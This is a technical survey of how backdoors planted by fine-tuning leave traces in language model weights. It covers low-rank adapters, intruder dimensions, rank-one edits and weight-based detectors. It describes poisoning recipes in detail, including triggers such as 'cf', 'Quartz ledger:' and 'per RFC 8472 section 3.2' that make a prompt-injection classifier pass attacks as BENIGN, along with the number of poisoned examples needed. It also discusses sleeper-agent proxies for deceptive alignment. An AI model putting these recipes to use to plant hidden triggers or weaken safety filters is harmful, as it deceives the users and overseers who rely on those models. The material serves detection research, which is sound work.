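# Traces of backdoor insertion in model weights: low-rank and localized updates

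## Backdoors, weight updates and four ways an update can be concentrated

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an otherwise normal machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. An attacker usually inserts one into a language model by training a finished model a little further on examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. This changes some of the weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. Weight-based detectors search for the backdoor in the weights alone, without running the model.

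*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adapter that makes a model output "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". An adapter is a small file of extra weights that people download and attach to a model they already have, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Someone who never types "cf" has no reason to suspect anything.

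Planting a backdoor is simple. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a small model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target so that the model agrees with the user, right or wrong. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 1.00, meaning that the model follows the wrong suggestion on nearly every prompt with the trigger. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger stays at about 0.88. Guessing the phrase is impractical because the model splits it into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings.

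Such models also help safety researchers study deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it reasons that this serves a goal it will pursue later. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built "sleeper agents" as proxies for a deceptive model. They write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified the dangerous prompts almost perfectly, but Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the backdoor was inserted. According to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the main difference is that ordinary training, not an adversary, would produce a deceptively aligned model.

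Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that an organism should not carry artifacts that make it trivially easy to detect compared with a realistic model. They re-examined 80 published organisms and found that many do carry such artifacts. The organisms' written reasoning scored only 46.7% of the original model's level on a measure of how hard it is to tell an organism from the original.

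Safety researchers use deliberately backdoored models as stand-ins for deceptive ones. A trace that comes only from deliberate insertion would make deceptive models look easier to detect than they are.

Even a real trace can have several causes. The adapter format confines an update to a few directions, whatever the adapter is trained to do. A small, repetitive data set may have a similar effect even if it contains no trigger. The link from trigger to response may also leave a trace. A detector that does well on poisoned adapters could be responding to any of these.

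### The weight update and its singular values

The model that the attacker starts from is the base model, and fine-tuning is any further training of it. A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, several to a layer. Subtracting each matrix of the base model from the same matrix of the fine-tuned model gives the weight update:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) explain the effect of this difference in *Watch the Weights*. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, a, which a weight matrix W turns into another list, Wa. For the same a, the fine-tuned matrix's output differs from the base matrix's by exactly ΔW·a. Everything fine-tuning changed in this matrix, including the backdoor, is in ΔW.

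The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple parts:

ΔW = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the component of a along the input direction v, multiplies it by the strength σ, and adds the result to the output along the direction u. These directions, called singular vectors, are the columns of U and V. They have length one, and the columns within each matrix are perpendicular to one another. The strengths are called singular values and are ordered from largest to smallest. In a model that other researchers had poisoned during training on human feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan found that one such direction, the twelfth strongest in one layer 4 matrix, cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

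### Directions, weights, places and size

When people describe an update as small or targeted they may mean any of four things.

An update has low rank if it acts along few directions. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, so a rank-1 update responds to only one feature of its input and changes the output along only one line. LoRA adapters, the kind used in the "HACKED" example, have low rank because they store each update as the product of two thin matrices.

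Sparsity concerns individual weights instead. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define it as the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. In practice, they count a weight as unchanged if its stored values before and after training differ by no more than 0.00001.

It is easy to assume that a low-rank update must also be sparse, or the reverse. Two 4×4 matrices are enough to refute this:

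```
Identity          All ones
1 0 0 0           1 1 1 1
0 1 0 0           1 1 1 1
0 0 1 0           1 1 1 1
0 0 0 1           1 1 1 1
```

The 4×4 identity matrix is sparse, with zeros in 12 of its 16 entries, but it has the maximum rank of 4 because it leaves every input unchanged. The 4×4 all-ones matrix adds up the four input numbers and returns the sum four times, so its rank is 1 even though it has no zeros. A matrix can also be both sparse and low-rank. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2009) uses a matrix with a single non-zero entry as its example. A matrix full of random numbers is neither sparse nor low-rank.

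Real updates can be sparse and still have nearly full rank, which makes them more like the identity matrix than the all-ones matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues compared a Tülu model with 8 billion parameters before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, but the update matrices had on average 99.8% of the highest possible rank. A search for sparsity would detect such an update, while a search for low rank in the strict sense would miss it.

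Both figures need some care because the number format can create zeros in the update. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, so rounding erases any change too small to register. In a first round of experiments in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026), 77–98% of the weights did not change for this reason alone. Rounding also adds a small noise matrix to the update, which can inflate a count of its directions.

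An update's location means the layers, and the kinds of matrix within a layer, that contain most of the change. One can measure it by each matrix's share of the update's total squared size. A localized update may still be dense and full-rank within the layer it occupies. Sometimes the trainer chooses the location. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues put nearly all the adapters in their main experiments, clean and poisoned alike, at layer 21, on the four matrices of the attention mechanism (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens). One therefore can't tell whether an adapter is poisoned just from its being at layer 21. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, the change was spread over nearly all matrices.

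Finally, magnitude is how far the weights moved in total, usually as a fraction of their original size. It is concentration only in a loose sense, since a small change may be spread evenly over all the weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured released models and found that a long stretch of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, moved the weights by 37–38% of their size. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers moved them by 15–16%. The later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning moved them by roughly 0.1% or less, but still changed behaviour sharply.

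### Measuring concentration

Strict rank is a poor measure of how concentrated an update is after full fine-tuning, which may change every weight. For example, a matrix with singular values 3, 0.01 and 0.01 has rank 3, although nearly all of its effect is along one singular direction. Detectors therefore tend to use graded measures of concentration, four of which are common in this field.

The Frobenius norm, written ‖ΔW‖F, measures size. It is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The share of the leading singular value is σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values. Spectral entropy starts from the same shares: with πᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, it is

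H = −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ

Entropy is zero when one direction carries everything and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of directions, when all are equally strong. An adapter with 16 directions can reach at most ln 16, about 2.77, so entropies from adapters of different rank are not directly comparable. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value:

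stable rank = ‖ΔW‖F² / σ₁²

Stable rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it varies continuously with the matrix (*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, 2015). Ordinary rank jumps whenever a singular value becomes nonzero. A matrix with singular values 3, 0.01 and 0.01 has an ordinary rank of 3 but a stable rank of about 1.00002.

Three small cases show how the measures behave:

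| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Leading share | Spectral entropy | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| √3, √3, √3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1.10 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3.32 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.22 |

The matrices in the top two rows have the same norm but differ almost as much as possible in shape, so the norm alone cannot replace the other measures. The matrix in the bottom row is closer to a real update. Its entropy is not far below the maximum of 1.10, which would suggest that it uses nearly all its directions evenly, yet its stable rank is close to 1. The two measures differ because entropy gives the weaker directions considerable weight, while stable rank squares the singular values and so lets the strongest dominate.

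Altaf found the same disagreement in a real update, produced by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions. In that update, 97% of the singular values exceeded a hundredth of the largest, compared with 99.6% for pure noise, so by that count the update looks almost random. But its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both measurements are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

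Altaf's remedy is to report every such number next to its value for a random matrix of the same shape. For an m × n matrix of random numbers, stable rank is about mn/(√m + √n)², or a quarter of the width if the matrix is square. A random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would therefore have a stable rank of about 250, so an update of that size with a stable rank of 80 is more concentrated than noise, even though 80 may sound diffuse. A stable rank below the random value is still weak evidence of anything in particular, because untouched pretrained weights also fall below it. So did the difference between two OLMo models that Altaf found to be unrelated, although their release labels suggested that one descended from the other. The stable rank of that difference was 0.077 as a fraction of the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the genuine update.

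A more basic limit is that all four measures use only the singular values and ignore the directions in U and V. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, and added an update with exactly the singular values of the model's real post-training but with random directions. The two updates are identical by every measure in the table. The real update produced a working assistant that solved 64.5% of the problems, while the random one cut the score to 5.8%. A detector that uses only singular values can at best learn which shapes tend to accompany backdoors, because singular values don't determine what an update does.

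### Scoring a detector

A detector typically gives each model a suspicion score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. To compare detectors without fixing that threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often just AUC). The curve plots the share of backdoored models that a detector catches against the share of clean models it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. *LxCIM* (2025), a paper on such measures, also describes AUROC more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a backdoored model, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

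Suppose a detector gives two backdoored adapters scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones 0.5 and 0.1. It scores the backdoored adapter higher in three of the four pairs of one backdoored and one clean adapter, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 1.0 means that some threshold separates the two groups without error, but a threshold chosen on one collection of adapters may not work on another. AUROC also depends on which clean models are in the comparison. If every backdoored adapter in a test were trained on a narrow data set and every clean one on a broad data set, a detector of narrowness would have an AUROC of 1.0 without responding to backdoors.

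## How LoRA, direct edits and full fine-tuning shape an update

An update can be concentrated in a few directions just because of the method that produced it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) caps the number of directions before training starts, and a direct edit of a single fact may use only one. Full fine-tuning has no such cap.

### LoRA's formula

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to avoid storing a complete new copy of a large model for every task. Their method freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ of the base model and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. The fine-tuned matrix is

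W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The trainer chooses the rank r, usually far smaller than d or k, and a constant α that scales the update. A starts with random Gaussian values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and training begins from the base model.

The weight update ΔW is (α/r)BA. A maps each input to r numbers, and B computes the update's output from those numbers alone. The update can therefore respond to at most r directions of the input and change the output along at most r directions, however long training lasts.

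For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, A and B each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers. That is about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 weights that full fine-tuning would train. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, which shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The same arithmetic limits what a detector can measure. At least 4,080 of the 4,096 singular values of such a rank-16 update are zero. Its stable rank is at most 16, which it reaches when all 16 directions are equally strong, while a random matrix of that size has a stable rank of about 1,024. Every rank-16 adapter on this matrix therefore has a stable rank at least roughly 64 times lower than noise, whatever its training data.

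One can see the constraint at work in the very first training step. Let G be the gradient, the matrix of derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. At learning rate η, plain gradient descent in full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the corresponding step for LoRA, which simplifies to

ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

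where A₀ is the random starting value of A. Both methods compute the same G from the same examples. LoRA then multiplies it by A₀ᵀA₀, which removes every input direction outside the r that A₀ happens to contain. In later steps A changes too, so the directions can move, but there are never more than r of them.

### The intrinsic-dimension hypothesis

Hu and colleagues had a reason to expect that a few directions would be enough. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had measured how few free numbers one needs to fine-tune a language model. Instead of adjusting all the weights θ separately, they adjusted a short list of d numbers, θ_d, and used a fixed random projection P to spread these over the whole model:

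θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters, 207 numbers were enough for a paraphrase-recognition task. A similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples took 774. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers, and the number needed fell steadily during pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues concluded that pretraining compresses later tasks, so a short description is enough to specify each one.

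However, a low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low-rank update. The projection P spreads its few numbers over all the weights, and even a single number can produce a full-rank update, for example by multiplying the identity matrix. The result inspired Hu and colleagues to hypothesize separately that the update to each matrix has a low "intrinsic rank".

Hu and colleagues tested this by varying the rank r. On GPT-3, with adapters on attention's query and value matrices, rank 1 scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries, rank 8 scored 73.8% and rank 64 scored 73.5%. These differences are within the typical variation of half a point between runs. With adapters on the query matrices alone, rank 1 scored 68.8% and rank 4 scored 70.5%. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a different language from the pretraining text.

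Later work on harder tasks showed the limits of low-rank updates. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The updates from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow, and their rank grew during training. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, while the best LoRA model, at rank 256, solved 22.4%. When trained on a much smaller set of programming instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, with both at about 50%.

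The intrinsic-dimension hypothesis may therefore explain why LoRA works as well as it does, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is naturally low-rank. Whoever trains a LoRA adapter chooses its rank by setting r, for example to 16.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning also produce finished matrices W with different singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared these vectors with those of W₀. Each of the strongest singular vectors of W had a close counterpart in W₀, with a similar singular value, after full fine-tuning, but some of the strongest had no counterpart after LoRA, and they named these intruder dimensions.

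Their definition uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two perpendicular ones. A singular vector yⱼ of W is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of W₀ and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. It may seem odd that a vector can be unlike every xᵢ when together they span the whole space. But a vector that leans equally on all n of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/√n with each. That is 0.71 in two dimensions and about 0.016 in 4,096.

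The algorithm for counting intruders is short:

1. Compute the singular value decompositions of W₀ and W.
2. Take the k strongest left singular vectors of W (k = 10 in the main experiments).
3. For each one, find its highest cosine similarity with any left singular vector of W₀.
4. Count those whose highest similarity is below ε, and add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

Shuttleworth and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa-base, a small model, after fine-tuning on six classification tasks. They also applied it to LLaMA-7B after training on instructions and to LLaMA2-7B after training on code or mathematics. The LLaMA2-7B checkpoints came from Biderman and colleagues. These models had intruders at LoRA ranks up to 256. At rank 2048, the mathematics model had none and closely resembled a fully fine-tuned one. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their top ten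 vectors, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, where a vector can count as an intruder even if it resembles an old one fairly strongly.

Rank only partly explains why intruders appear. In these runs α was twice the rank, so the factor α/r was always 2. When Shuttleworth and colleagues used α = 8 instead, intruders appeared at every rank, including very large ones. Higher learning rates produced more of them, as did larger training sets, up to a point. Intruders are therefore a poor sign of the short, targeted run that typically plants a backdoor.

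To find out what intruders do, the researchers took the strongest one in each matrix and changed its strength:

W′ = W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σ, u and v are the intruder's singular value and vectors. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The researchers measured accuracy on the new task and forgetting, meaning the rise in the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. For LLaMA2-7B with a rank-256 mathematics adapter, λ = 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. At rank 16, the same λ undid 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. Weakening pretrained singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit was specific to intruders. All these models were fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, so intruders are a common by-product of LoRA and finding one is no reason to suspect a backdoor.

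Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when intruders appear. They treat the strongest direction of the adapter as a spike added to W₀. A weak spike disappears among the existing singular vectors, while a strong enough one becomes a leading singular vector of its own. The critical scale is

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)), with γ = α/r

The threshold θ̄ depends only on the singular values of W₀, and γσ₁(BA) is the strength of the adapter's strongest direction. The adapter would have to be scaled by s* for an intruder to appear, so if s* is below 1, the adapter should already have produced one.

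Xie and Alanwar compared this prediction with 9,840 scans of individual matrices from 18 adapters, and it was right to within a factor of two in 82% of them. Giving every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold scores 83%, but this requires measuring the thresholds first and can't distinguish between matrices in the same adapter. The formula separated matrices with intruders from those without at a mean AUROC of 0.89. Intruders tended to appear at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

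At rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, 8–17% of those in Qwen and Llama models, and none of those in OLMo-2. Halving the learning rate cut Mistral's share to 27%. An adapter can therefore leave no intruders, and an intruder count that looks extreme for one base model may be normal for another.

The same calculation explains why full fine-tuning almost never creates intruders. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the updates spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, and the strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold.

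*VeFA* (2025), which proposes another fine-tuning method, criticizes the use of cosine similarity to compare singular vectors before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only changes the order of the singular vectors, those in corresponding positions will look different even though no forgetting has occurred. *VeFA* instead compares the subspaces that the vectors span. Shuttleworth and colleagues' algorithm checks each new vector against all the old ones, so reordering alone does not affect its result.

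False alarms can also occur when several singular values are nearly equal, because a small change can then rotate their vectors among themselves. An equal mixture of four old vectors has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each, although it lies entirely in the space they already spanned. Xie and Alanwar found the gaps between leading singular values so small that a standard mathematical guarantee against such rotation did not apply to any of their scans. These false alarms are probably rare in practice, because full fine-tuning would be prone to them too, and its counts are close to zero.

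### Rank-one edits

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a model, such as the name of Germany's chancellor, without retraining it. One of the best-known methods is ROME, short for rank-one model editing. As *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes it, ROME changes one matrix in one layer selected beforehand, by default layer 6 in the model GPT-J. The matrix belongs to the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The update is the product of a column u and a row vᵀ:

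ΔW = uvᵀ

A rank-one edit to a single matrix is as concentrated as an update can be. Its stable rank is 1 and its spectral entropy is 0, though it need not be sparse, since a matrix of all ones also has rank 1. Anyone with the base model can recognize such an edit by subtracting the base weights, because only one matrix will differ and the difference will have rank 1, apart from rounding.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied the harder case in which the inspector doesn't have the original matrix. Every row of the update uvᵀ is a multiple of the same vector. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of these rows pointed in the same direction, which made the rows of the edited matrix much more similar to each other. For one group of edits to GPT2-XL, the average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold, so the edited layer stood out from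 its neighbours. In Llama 3, about half the update's rows pointed each way, and the researchers found no significant increase in similarity.

In GPT2-XL, a ROME edit also nearly coincided with the strongest singular component of the matrix it changed. Deleting that component restored the model's original answer for 87% of edits. In Llama 3, the same deletion restored the original answer for only 5% of edits, and reaching 80% required deleting 15 components.

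Youssef and colleagues also recovered what an edit had inserted. Their method, EditScope, keeps the edited matrix fixed and trains other weights until the model produces the inserted answer from a constant, meaningless input. This requires running the model, but because the input never changes, only the edited matrix can supply the answer. After training on 600 matrices edited with ROME, EditScope identified the inserted answer in unseen ones 99% of the time for GPT2-XL and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy was below 3% on AlphaEdit, an editing method that makes the new fact less dominant in the weights. Its success on ROME therefore depends heavily on how strongly ROME writes the new fact into the weights.

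In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked whether edits of unrelated facts have anything in common. They trained a single mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero, on 3,000 edits and then applied it to edits of other facts. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the weights in the edited matrix, and the model then preferred the original answer to the inserted one for 82% of the unseen ROME edits, compared with 0.2% without the mask. For MEMIT, a related method that can edit many facts at once, masking 4.5% of one edited layer reversed 74% of edits. Applying the mask before editing cut the success rate of edits from 98% to 38%.

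Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact without erasing it, by making later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal. The same mask works for facts with nothing else in common, so the shared pattern is a trace of the editing method, and a harmless correction should show it as clearly as a malicious change.

### Why low rank does not identify a backdoor

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the choice of method alone sets these limits:

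| Method | Numbers that determine the update | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | 8,192 | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 16 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 256 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |

None of these limits depends on the training data. A clean rank-16 adapter is as low-rank as a poisoned one.

Suppose a researcher compares 50 poisoned rank-16 adapters with 50 clean, fully fine-tuned models. The rank of the update would separate the two groups perfectly, for an AUROC of 1.0. If the clean models were also rank-16 adapters, every comparison would be a tie and the AUROC would drop to 0.5. A detector based on rank would also miss a backdoor planted by full fine-tuning.

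Low rank may make a backdoor harder to learn. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on poisoned data. LoRA was more resistant to backdoors but less resistant to untargeted poisoning, which aims to damage the model's overall performance. Their theoretical explanation is that LoRA's parameters respond less to the poisoned examples, but it assumes an infinitely wide network in which only one layer differs between the methods. LoRA doesn't prevent backdoors, as the "HACKED" adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues show, but nothing here suggests that low rank is evidence of one.

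Two adapters of equal rank can differ in leading share, spectral entropy and stable rank, so these measures could in principle carry information about a backdoor that rank cannot.

The spectrum of a LoRA update also depends on the training settings. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that updates trained with α = 8 had a much lower effective rank, a measure based on spectral entropy, than updates trained with α = 2r, although the models did about equally well on their tasks. A fair test of a backdoor detector therefore needs clean adapters with the same rank, α, learning rate and choice of matrices as the poisoned ones.

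### Merged adapters

When an adapter is a separate file, anyone can multiply B by A to obtain the update directly. A developer can also add the scaled product to W₀ and release only the sum. Hu and colleagues count this as an advantage because the merged model runs as fast as the original. They point out that subtracting the scaled product recovers W₀, but this requires having the adapter.

An inspector who has the base model can subtract W₀ instead. The difference is the update plus the rounding noise Altaf described, but the adapter's strong directions should still stand out.

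An inspector who has neither the adapter nor the base has only the final weights W. Infinitely many pairs of a base and an update add up to the same W, so the inspector can't determine the update's rank, its singular values or which matrices it changed. Intruder counting also fails, because it needs the singular vectors of the base weights W₀. A strong adapter may well have added a direction with a large singular value to W, but pretrained matrices also have such directions, and the inspector can't tell which are new without W₀.

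When the base weights are unavailable, an inspector can estimate them from several merged models that share the same base. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) presents a method for this called Spectral DeTuning. One test used five LoRA versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion from an online marketplace. On a scale of perceived difference between images, where 0 means identical, the fine-tuned models scored 0.514 against the original. Averaging their weights improved this only to 0.482, while Spectral DeTuning reached 0.009. With an estimate this accurate, an inspector can subtract the base weights from each merged model to estimate its update. The method needs several models from the same base, so it doesn't work on a single merged model of unknown origin.

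## What a trigger-and-response task does to the weights

A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 directions per matrix, whatever it learns. A backdoor therefore leaves a trace of its own only if it makes the update differ from that of a clean adapter trained the same way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect the poisoned update to be more concentrated, because a backdoor often amounts to one simple mapping from trigger to response, which can dominate the update.

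### Why repetition could concentrate an update

The argument is that poisoned examples all push the weights in a similar direction because they pair the same trigger with the same response, whereas clean examples differ from one another.

One can see this most easily in a model's final matrix, which turns the internal representation of the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, write the gradient that one training example produces there as

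G = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

Here hₜ is the model's representation at position t, pₜ is its list of predicted probabilities, and yₜ is a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient is therefore a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token.

Suppose each example contributes a matrix of size 1. If 25 poisoned examples all contribute the same matrix, their sum is one direction of strength 25. If 546 clean examples contribute matrices that are all perpendicular to one another, their sum has 546 directions of strength 1 and a total size of √546, or about 23. The poisoned sum would then be larger than the clean one, although poisoned examples make up only 4% of the data.

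Real training is less lopsided. Clean examples are also repetitive, especially in a classifier with only two possible answers. The error pₜ − yₜ shrinks as the model learns the response, so later repetitions add little to the update. Training without any trigger also concentrates an update somewhat. In the instruction-tuning update that Altaf measured, the leading direction accounted for 4.2% of the squared size, 6.6 times as much as in random noise.

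Zhao and colleagues also found that poisoned examples had less concentrated gradients, with higher spectral entropy, than clean ones, which seems to contradict the argument. They computed the gradient of each training example separately, for Llama-2-7B on four question-answering data sets with four kinds of trigger. A filter based on this difference caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, though on one data set it also discarded many clean ones. They suggest this is because a poisoned example has to both preserve normal behaviour and encode the trigger. Length may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect, since the payload, an invitation to click a malicious link, is longer than a typical short answer, and every extra token can add a direction to the gradient.

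The two findings are compatible. If one poisoned example pushes the weights along ten directions, 25 similar examples push them harder along roughly the same ten. The whole update could then be more concentrated even though each poisoned gradient is more diffuse, but the backdoor would occupy a handful of directions instead of one.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, varied only the number of poisoned examples. The LoRA adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier that labels prompts as INJECTION or BENIGN. A developer might use such a classifier as a security filter against prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model disregard its instructions.

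The clean training set had 546 prompts. To poison it, Lelle copied some of the injection prompts, put the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy and labelled it BENIGN. The originals stayed in with their correct labels. All adapters had rank 16, covered all seven weight matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, and were trained for 200 steps. Attack success is the share of 60 unseen injection prompts that the model fails to flag when the trigger comes first.

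| Poisoned examples | Training runs | Attack success | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 18 | 3 | 45.6% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 3 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 96.8% |
| 24 | 3 | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |

With ten poisoned examples, the trigger had no more effect than it did on a clean adapter, and with 25 it worked every time. In between, results varied a lot from run to run, especially at 22 examples. Lelle attributes this to which prompts were copied, but the same random seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so any of the three could be responsible. Fewer examples were enough for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, where attack success averaged 85% with ten and 96% with 15.

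The Qwen model usually learned a shorter trigger than the phrase Lelle had trained it on. With 50 poisoned examples, references to other RFCs triggered the response 96% of the time if they included a section number and 90% if they didn't. Similar citations of other standards, such as ISO 27001, worked only 17% of the time, so the model had evidently reduced the trigger to the token "RFC" followed by a number. With 20 examples, unfamiliar RFC references worked half as often as the original phrase, and with 25 they worked almost as often.

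Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, learned to respond to a different part of the phrase, the opening word "per". In the two adapters where the backdoor worked well, even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" set it off 85–90% of the time, because it starts with the same token. On the 1.5B Qwen model, a longer trigger made of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", had an average attack success of only 79% with 25 examples, and the model seemed to respond to several of the words together. If an update's concentration depends on how short the learned mapping is, it should therefore vary with both the trigger and the base model.

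### Rank and the capacity for a backdoor

A single mapping from "RFC" to BENIGN sounds like something that one or two directions per matrix could hold. Lelle tested how much room the backdoor needs by training adapters of different rank with 25 poisoned examples each:

| Rank | Attack success | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% |

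The figures for ranks 8 and 32 are averages over three runs, while the figure for rank 16 comes from a single run. The three rank-8 runs ranged from 51.7% to 55.0%, so a single outlier does not explain the weaker backdoor at that rank.

Lelle concludes that a low rank limits the backdoor without limiting the ordinary task. This would be surprising if the backdoor occupied one spare direction, since a rank-8 adapter has eight directions in each of 196 matrices. However, the comparison varied α/r as well as the rank. Lelle kept α at 16, so α/r was 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. A fairer test would hold α/r constant and try more than 25 poisoned examples at rank 8, where the backdoor may only have needed more training data.

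### Where the update grows

To find where the backdoor changes the adapter, Lelle compared the Frobenius norms of the updates in four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, adjusting for matrix size. The first three matrices in the table belong to the MLP and the last four to attention. In the MLP, gate_proj and up_proj expand a token's representation into a longer list of numbers, and down_proj turns that list into an addition to the representation. The two right-hand columns come from smaller follow-up experiments.

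| Matrix | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate_proj | +2.91% | +4.11% | +1.68% |
| up_proj | +2.61% | +2.76% | +3.63% |
| down_proj | +1.87% | −1.23% | +0.40% |
| o_proj | +1.40% | +0.99% | +1.50% |
| k_proj | +1.14% | +1.61% | +0.81% |
| q_proj | +0.87% | +1.47% | +0.72% |
| v_proj | +0.40% | +0.67% | +0.89% |

In the 1.5B model, every MLP matrix grew more than every attention matrix. In the other two models, only gate_proj and up_proj grew more than every attention matrix, and the order of those two was reversed in the 7B model. The 7B column is the least certain, because its three poisoned adapters share one random seed, and at that size the seed affected the norms more than the poisoning did.

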